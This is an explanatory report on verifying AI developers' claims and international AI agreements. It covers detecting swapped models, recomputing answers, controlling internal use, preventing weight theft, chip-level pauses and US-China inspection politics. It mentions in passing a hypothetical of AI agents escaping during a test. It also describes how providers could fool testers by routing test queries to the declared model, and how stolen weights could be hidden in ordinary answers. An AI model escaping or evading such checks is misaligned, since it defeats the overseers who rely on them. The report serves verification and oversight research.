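Safeguards are easier to test. If a developer declares that a filter stops 99 per cent of one kind of dangerous request, a tester who sends 300 such requests should see about three get through. If the declared rate is true, the chance of 12 or more getting through is below one in 10,000. The result applies only to the tester's type of account, because a developer can set weaker filters for selected customers.

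*The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that governments need ways to stop AI systems already in operation, as well as rules that apply before release. Confirming that a model has been withdrawn is much harder than confirming its release, because customers will notice when a service ends but can't tell whether the developer's own staff are still using the model.

### Detecting a swapped model from its answers

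A language model's output is partly random, so one different answer is weak evidence that the model has changed. A tester has to ask the same questions many times and compare how often each answer appears.

Suppose the declared model answers "yes" to a question 60 per cent of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 50 per cent of the time. If the tester accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, about 385 answers from each model give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But if the company sends only a tenth of its traffic to the substitute, the gap shrinks to one percentage point and the tester needs about 38,000 answers from each. At $10 per million tokens, 38,000 answers of 100 tokens would still cost only $38, plus the prompts.

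In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared whole passages of text instead of single words. With an average of ten answers to each prompt, their test had a median 77 per cent chance of detecting the alterations they tried. When they tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the original models. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, 31 unaltered services would produce only one or two alarms.

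Gao and colleagues could run the original themselves because Meta had published it. When a model is secret, testers can only compare its answers with earlier ones. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made this kind of comparison and reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent between March and June 2023. OpenAI had labelled the two versions with different dates, so this was not a secret swap. The test could not have shown the cause, because new instructions or filters can alter answers as much as a new model does.

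A company trying to deceive testers could also recognise their questions and send those to the declared model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several such tricks and found that tests based only on text were weak against subtle or adaptive ones. The tests were stronger when they could use the probabilities the model assigns to each word, but many companies don't provide these.

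### Recomputing a sample of answers

A monitor with access to the model can run a stricter check, which resembles the re-execution of training:

1. The developer commits to the model with a hash.
2. It records each prompt, answer and setting, including the random numbers used to choose the words.
3. The verifier picks some of the answers at random.
4. It runs the committed model on a trusted cluster and compares the results.

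If 1 per cent of the answers came from another model, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. Checking an answer also takes less time than writing one, because the verifier already has the full answer and can process all its words at once.

Small rounding differences between chips complicate the comparison, as they do in training. Exact reproduction avoids the problem, and the 2026 experiment described earlier achieved it on Nvidia hardware. Other methods tolerate the differences. In one, *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025), the provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. In the paper's experiments, the fingerprints exposed every changed model, prompt or number format without a false alarm. They take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a service that writes a trillion tokens a day would need about 8 terabytes to store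 each day's fingerprints.

The method in *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) needs no fingerprint if the provider and the verifier use the same random numbers. The researchers tested whether it could detect that a provider had secretly compressed a model to make it cheaper to run. When they paired compressed and uncompressed models at random, the compressed one looked more suspicious within 300 tokens in more than 99.9 per cent of pairs.

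These are good results, but they come from openly available models in research settings and cover only recorded answers. If the developer runs a second model on other machines and keeps no log, every sampled answer will still pass. The hash also doesn't show whether the model is safe. Evaluators would have to record the hash of the model they tested so that the verifier could confirm that customers were getting the same one.

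### Internal use and copied models

Outsiders can test a public model as soon as it is released, but an internal model may have no users outside the company. According to an Axios report relayed by Exame, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic described unreleased models as more capable than anything on sale and harder to control. Some of these models may never be released. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risks.

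In November, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop its successors. Safety and security research is exempt, according to Tech Trenches, and Anthropic decides what belongs in that category. A researcher could use the same model on the same computer for both permitted and forbidden work. To check the rule, a monitor would need to know when training ended, have records of who used the model, and see enough of the work to judge its purpose. METR's embedded researchers are better placed to see such records than any outside inspector.

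Copied models are harder still to control. Copying a developer's files leaves the originals in place, so nothing appears to be missing. The 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example fits on an ordinary storage drive, and a thief could run it on one server with eight chips, which a satellite search would not find. Monitors can confirm that a particular disk is blank, but not that no other copy exists.

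Preventing copies from leaving is more practical. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make them harder to steal. A thief who controls an inference server might also hide pieces of the model in its ordinary answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues showed in 2025 that recomputing answers limits how much a thief can hide. On a model with 30 billion parameters, their method cut this to less than 0.5 per cent of the original amount, with one false alarm in 10,000, so removing the model would take more than 200 times as long.

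Developers have to give notice before releasing a model because nobody can reliably recall a copied one. They also have to give notice before internal use if the danger is that the model could escape or speed up the development of its successor. A 14-day waiting period is shorter than the 24 days needed for inspection and judgement in the Vienna example. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days for federal law, which would leave at least five weeks for a response if the developer notified the monitors at the start.

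### The hardwired pause

More than two dozen researchers published a working paper in early October 2026 on how to build a training pause into chips. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making *inference-only chips*. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the co-authors, explained the plan to Nautilus. The new chips would restrict operations that training needs, and designers could also make them run only approved models. Inspectors would register and monitor existing chips while owners gradually retired them.

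One way to make such a chip is to build the model into its circuits. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers in China, proposes such a design. The company Taalas is already working on similar chips. According to AI Central, Taalas claims that it can put a new model on a chip by changing only two of about 100 metal layers, and can deliver the chip in about two months. Such chips would also make it harder to swap models, since a developer would have to replace the hardware. But inspectors would need to check at the factory which model went into those two layers.

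The plan halts production of training chips, which addresses a weakness in pauses that let production continue. The forum post *AI breakout time* applies a concept from the Iran nuclear deal, breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to reach a forbidden goal. A country that doubles its stock of training chips during a pause can complete the same forbidden training run in about half the time. *Agreements Have a Clock* warns that a secret programme would therefore catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, even if everyone had complied until then.

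Holliday suggested a pause of perhaps ten years. He, Fithian and an economist wrote in Mint that a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They acknowledged that it might not last without a complete enough census of existing chips.

Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, claims that governments could find and control more than 99.9 per cent of those chips. Purchase and tax records would help, but public research has come nowhere near that figure. Epoch AI has matched only about 15 per cent of leading AI chips to buildings. Even if Krueger is right, governments could still miss almost 0.1 per cent of the world's stock, or about 20,000 H100-equivalents, which is enough for the training run in the worked example.

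Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train. A run ten times as large would take 20,000 chips at least 17 years, so that many chips would pose little threat to a pause today. But if the computing needed for the same result halved every year, after six years the same chips could finish the run in three to five months. If it halved every two years, reaching that point would take 12 years, which is longer than the planned pause. Both rates are invented, and efficiency might improve more slowly when researchers have fewer chips for experiments. Still, they show that the ten-year claim depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, which the pause itself does not control.

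It is also uncertain how well a chip can prevent training while allowing inference. Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, fine-tuned existing models using only the operations of inference. Their method falls far short of training a frontier model from scratch. It would fail on a chip with a fixed model, but it might work on a more flexible inference-only chip.

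Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. The co-authors assume that the United States and China would both want to pause if each could verify that the other had stopped. Until the old chips are gone, verification would depend on the seals, meters and records proposed for ordinary data centres. Fithian told Nautilus that these tools are still being developed and will probably take some time to become reliable.

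## Would rival governments accept monitoring of AI computing?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had publicly committed to giving notice of training runs or admitting inspectors to data centres. Better monitoring equipment may not be enough to change this, because inspectors who see enough to confirm a declaration may also see things that would help their government in a conflict.

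Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented many agreements that would have benefited both sides. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could often gain by agreeing to arm less. A government could remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting the rival inspect whatever it liked, so that fear doesn't fully explain why they rarely agree. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

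Real inspections reveal more than that. If *m* is the chance that monitoring detects a violation, an agreement works only when

*m*<sub>min</sub> ≤ *m* ≤ *m*<sub>max</sub>

Monitoring must reveal enough that the inspected state does not do better by cheating, but not so much that its rival does better to exploit the information, by attacking or by arming, than to keep the agreement. Suppose the minimum level of monitoring is 60 per cent. If the inspected state can safely accept up to 80 per cent, negotiators can choose any level between the two. But if it keeps other military secrets in the same buildings, the maximum might be 40 per cent, and no level of monitoring would satisfy both governments.

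Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspectors, because spies and newspapers could follow a ship that took years to build in an open yard. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were. The head of its navy ministry worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

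Coe and Vaynman explain much of Iraq's obstruction after 1991 in the same way. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which had been hiding weapons programmes but also protected him from assassination. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

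The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes agree on inspections that protect military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept such visits itself. The eventual checks at the gate of the Votkinsk missile factory let inspectors identify a banned missile without learning the design of a permitted one.

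Officials may also use secrecy as an excuse. By 1987, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. So it is hard to know how many of the failures Coe and Vaynman describe were really due to fear of spying.

### A data centre with two kinds of customer

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them.

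| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: agreements with many ways to check them | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". Inspectors need close access to detect a violation, but that access exposes many other activities. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into this zone.

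Suppose the data centre with 20,000 chips in the earlier example rents 3,000 of them to an intelligence agency. Because the chips look the same whoever uses them, a monitor has to account for every chip in the building to confirm that the company has declared all its training. Even if she never sees the agency's work, she learns how much computing the agency has and, after enough visits, when it is busiest. A rival could take a sudden rise in use as a sign of a coming operation.

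The government could exclude the agency's chips from monitoring, but at 40 per cent utilisation those chips could perform 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, just short of the EU's threshold. It could also move them to a separate building, but the rival would want to know what was inside.

A rule about large training runs avoids part of the difficulty because it applies to military and civilian runs alike, so the monitor has to distinguish training from other computing but doesn't have to work out what the model is for. "Dead zone" therefore seems too pessimistic a label for notices of training, though it may fit a ban on particular military uses. The rule still doesn't protect the agency's secrets.

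### Notice without a limit

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set size. Neither country would have to limit its training, but failing to declare a large run would be a violation. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, offers the agreement as a test case and does not claim that the two governments are ready to sign it.

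National laws would make developers, cloud companies and owners of large clusters keep records that they could not secretly alter. A joint technical secretariat would receive a narrow selection of these records, compare them with lists of chips and request managed access if they didn't match. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. They would also need help from other countries that host chips or rent out computing.

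Daley worries most about a feedback loop in which the inspected country provides fewer records because it fears what its rival could infer from them. The missing records leave more doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which makes the inspected country more afraid of spying.

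Better monitoring technology can speed up this loop. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warned that tools for checking an agreement may also improve espionage. AI software could combine chip records with power use, satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when a developer will finish its next model. The inspected country also has to consider what more capable software might extract from the same records in five years.

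Suppose an agreement requires a 60 per cent chance of detection, and the records a country is willing to provide give only 50 per cent. New software would raise this to 65 per cent if the country kept providing the same records. But the country realises that the software can also reveal its spare computing capacity, so it withholds some records and the chance falls to 45 per cent. The two governments are then further from an agreement than they were before the new software.

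Coe and Vaynman say better satellites made possible the first American-Soviet limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after a similar proposal failed in the 1960s. The satellites helped because they needed no access to Soviet bases. Daley's argument applies mainly to records and access that a country must hand over, and no AI agreement has tested it yet.

He proposes separating the answer about compliance from all other information, which he calls *filterability*. The monitor might learn only that a run matched its notice. The inspected country could check what the monitor had collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors under New START used a simple version of this idea when they counted warheads under covers.

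Even yes-or-no answers can leak information if the monitor may ask many questions. She could ask whether a run used more than half of some maximum, then, depending on the answer, more than a quarter or three-quarters, and so on. Ten answers would narrow the total to about a thousandth of the range. The agreement would therefore have to fix the questions as well as the form of the answers. Daley wants experts to test whether information could leak through repeated questions or through combining the answers with other data.

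He cites research that reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole agreement against a determined government. The approach also can't restrict what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

### Three inspections or seven

Even with perfect filtering, governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven.

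As Daley points out, neither number came from a seismologist. Suppose that instruments left 20 unexplained tremors a year and that one was a bomb. Inspectors who chose tremors at random would find the bomb 15 per cent of the time with three visits and 35 per cent with seven. In the earlier deterrence example, a 20 per cent chance of detection was needed to deter a government that stood to gain 1 and lose 4, so three visits would be too few and seven would be enough. If the government stood to lose 9, a 10 per cent chance would deter it, and three visits would be enough. A scientist can estimate the number of unexplained tremors, but a violator's loss depends on how other governments would react.

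Technical evidence still mattered. A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the ban emphasised the conditions under which this would work best, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the digging. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher, a historian of verification, argues that both sides had real scientific support, but that science could not settle which standard to adopt.

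The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year allowed underground tests to continue. Besides the gap of four inspections, the obstacles included disagreements about how inspections should work and how to word the treaty.

An agreement on AI would invite the same argument. Monitors might be able to find a hidden site with 100,000 chips but not one with 5,000, and a politician who opposes any agreement can always point to a site too small to find. Whether this monitoring is adequate depends on what 5,000 chips could do and how much risk a government will tolerate.

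Daley suggests that experts from both sides test the equipment before negotiators take fixed positions. The experts would use agreed assumptions about how someone might cheat and would publish the uncertainty in their results. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on similar work for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI hardware and training methods would change many times over a period that long.

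### Three possible agreements

Daley's notice rule asks less of governments than two other recent proposals.

| Design | What governments would accept | Who would check | Whom it would suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal notice | Declaring large training runs, with no limit on them | A joint US-Chinese secretariat | Two rivals that fear surprise and doubt that any lead will last |
| Standing inspectorate | Continuous data on power, chips and cloud computing, plus visits | A new international organisation | A large group of countries, especially those with little intelligence capacity |
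| Ban on large training runs | A low limit on training and inspectors with ongoing access to chips | A technical body under a US-Chinese council | Governments that consider superintelligence an extreme danger |

The idea for the inspectorate comes from *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution 47 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors were also eight to nine times as likely to rely on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals.

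These figures show which arrangements negotiators chose, but not which ones worked. They suggest that Daley's joint secretariat would be unusual for an agreement between two countries, because the parties to such agreements have normally preferred to send their own people.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a permanent monitoring network backed by routine visits and challenge inspections. Unusual computing activity would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because governments rarely accuse a country that has a powerful ally. But a sensitive trigger would also send inspectors to many sites that had broken no rules.

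Recruiting inspectors could be difficult. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors would also need to update their procedures constantly as the technology changed.

Coe and Vaynman note that a third party could in principle avoid the conflict between transparency and secrecy by telling a rival only whether the inspected country had complied. Both governments would have to trust the third party to keep everything else secret, and Iraq's experience gives them a reason to doubt that it would.

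*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes the strictest proposal. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the total that triggers a notice in the EU, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

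Under the draft, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips at monitored sites until engineers developed tamper-resistant controls that reduced the need for visits. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which could undermine a limit based on computing.

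Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI, imposing costs on industry, risking leaks of secrets and losing the United States' lead. They also say that the political will for it does not exist. A government would accept these drawbacks only if it believed the danger from AI was very large. A government that feared a surprise from its rival more than it feared AI would have little reason to accept more than notice rules.

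### Would secrecy be worth more?

Even a simple notice helps a rival, who learns from it when to expect a new model and how much computing the developer thought worth using. A list of chips shows how quickly a country could expand its training and where it is short of equipment. Daley concludes that a country has no reason to warn its rival if it believes a small lead in AI will become a permanent advantage.

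The country that is behind may instead object that an agreement would keep it behind. In the 1930s, France wanted inspections partly to make sure that Germany stayed weaker. China could see a limit on new training the same way if American developers kept using powerful models that Chinese developers were no longer allowed to match. A rule that requires only notice avoids this objection, which is probably its greatest advantage over a ban.

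China would have another problem with the baseline. If smugglers have brought in as many restricted chips as American authorities believe, an honest list of the country's chips would help those authorities find the sellers. The two governments might have to agree that chips already in place would not lead to prosecutions or new sanctions, and Congress might reject such a deal.

Governments that warn each other of changes give up some secrecy, but they can also avoid spending money on false alarms. As an invented example, suppose that each year a government has a 30 per cent chance of starting a crash programme, at a cost of 100, because it wrongly fears a secret project by its rival. If reliable notice cuts that chance to 10 per cent, it saves the government an average of 20 a year. The government should accept the exchange if it values the lost secrecy at less than 20 a year, and refuse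 if it values it at more. The two sides need not trust each other or want to slow down, but both must think that avoiding a false alarm is worth more than keeping their own plans hidden.

That condition is most likely to hold when neither government is confident of staying ahead. It is least likely to hold just after one of them makes a breakthrough, which is when the other would most want a warning. An agreement would be easier to reach before anyone knows who will benefit from secrecy.

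### From Washington to Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led a first round of talks that month, and gives 27 November as the date of the next. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

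Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes his speech directly. Such exchanges could give experts a reason to start the joint testing that Daley recommends, although testing a model is different from checking how much computing went into it.

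The incident channel resembles an alternative that Vaynman and Volpe suggest for technologies in the dead zone, regulating behaviour instead of capabilities. Governments can observe harmful behaviour without entering each other's data centres, but they can respond only after the damage has begun. For example, a warning about AI agents that had escaped during a test would give the other government no information about the next model in training. Public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

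Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only a broader appeal by Xi to keep AI "under human control". Without a text, an outsider cannot tell which decisions the promise covers or check whether an army has kept it.

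At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Xi has called for more international cooperation and promoted open-source AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His proposals concern access to the technology and don't amount to an offer to open Chinese data centres to inspectors.

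Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to stay ahead. A government with that view may well value its own secrecy more than warning of its rival's actions. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* thinks farm trade offers easier progress than AI or chips.

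Some verification research has received government funding. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment on servers with H100 chips. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo does not name the government or say how much it paid. Amodo is a hardware company building its own pilot system for recomputing AI models' answers, so it has an interest in more funding for the field.

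In July 2026, prominent figures from the main AI developers asked the US government to support such tools. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also calls for the government to speed up verification research and prepare for international cooperation. It recommends extending the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. A larger lead might make China more willing to bargain, but it would give the United States more to lose from letting inspectors in.
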